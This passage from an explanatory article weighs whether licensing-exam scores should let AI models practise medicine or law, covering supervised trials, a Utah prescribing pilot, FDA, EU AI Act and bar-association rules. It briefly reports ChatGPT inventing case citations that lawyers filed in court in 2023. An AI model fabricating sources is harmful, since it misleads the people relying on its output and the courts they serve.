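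This objection is a strong argument against treating a pass as permission to practise, but a weaker one against using exams at all. A score on any fixed benchmark, including a clinical one, goes out of date when the model changes, and exams are among the easiest benchmarks to repeat. The critics' point also doesn't depend on models being worse than people, since an exam score would be poor evidence of a model's safety even if the model were safer than most doctors.

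### Supervised trials and licences

Another proposal is to treat a model more like a trainee, who starts with limited duties under supervision. Bean and colleagues recommend testing models with real users before any public release, starting with invented scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions if the results are good. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then studied such a system in a primary care clinic.

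The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions and doctors review its early decisions.

A licence of this kind could list the tasks a system may perform, require its maker to report errors, and allow the state to withdraw permission. But the threat of losing a licence would not deter a model, which has no career to protect as a doctor does, so the law would have to hold the company or a supervising professional responsible. Trials are also slow compared with model development. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, by which time newer models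 had replaced the ones they tested. A standard trial that could be repeated for each major version would help, although it would still cost far more than an exam.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

Existing rules mostly concern what a product is for and who is responsible for it. In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives such recommendations to patients. For products that need its permission, the FDA looks for evidence that they are safe and effective for their intended use, and a general exam score provides little such evidence.

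The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies many AI-based medical devices as high-risk, along with systems that help judges research and apply the law. Their makers must manage risks, document accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties take effect in stages.

The American Bar Association said in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512, that lawyers who use generative AI must understand its abilities and limits, protect clients' confidential information and check its output as far as the task requires. Lawyers remain responsible for the work, as a federal judge in New York made clear in 2023 when he fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

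None of these rules bases permission to use a system on its licensing exam score. Since January 2026, California has also prohibited AI developers from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, so a company could not call its chatbot a doctor there even if the chatbot had a perfect score on the USMLE.
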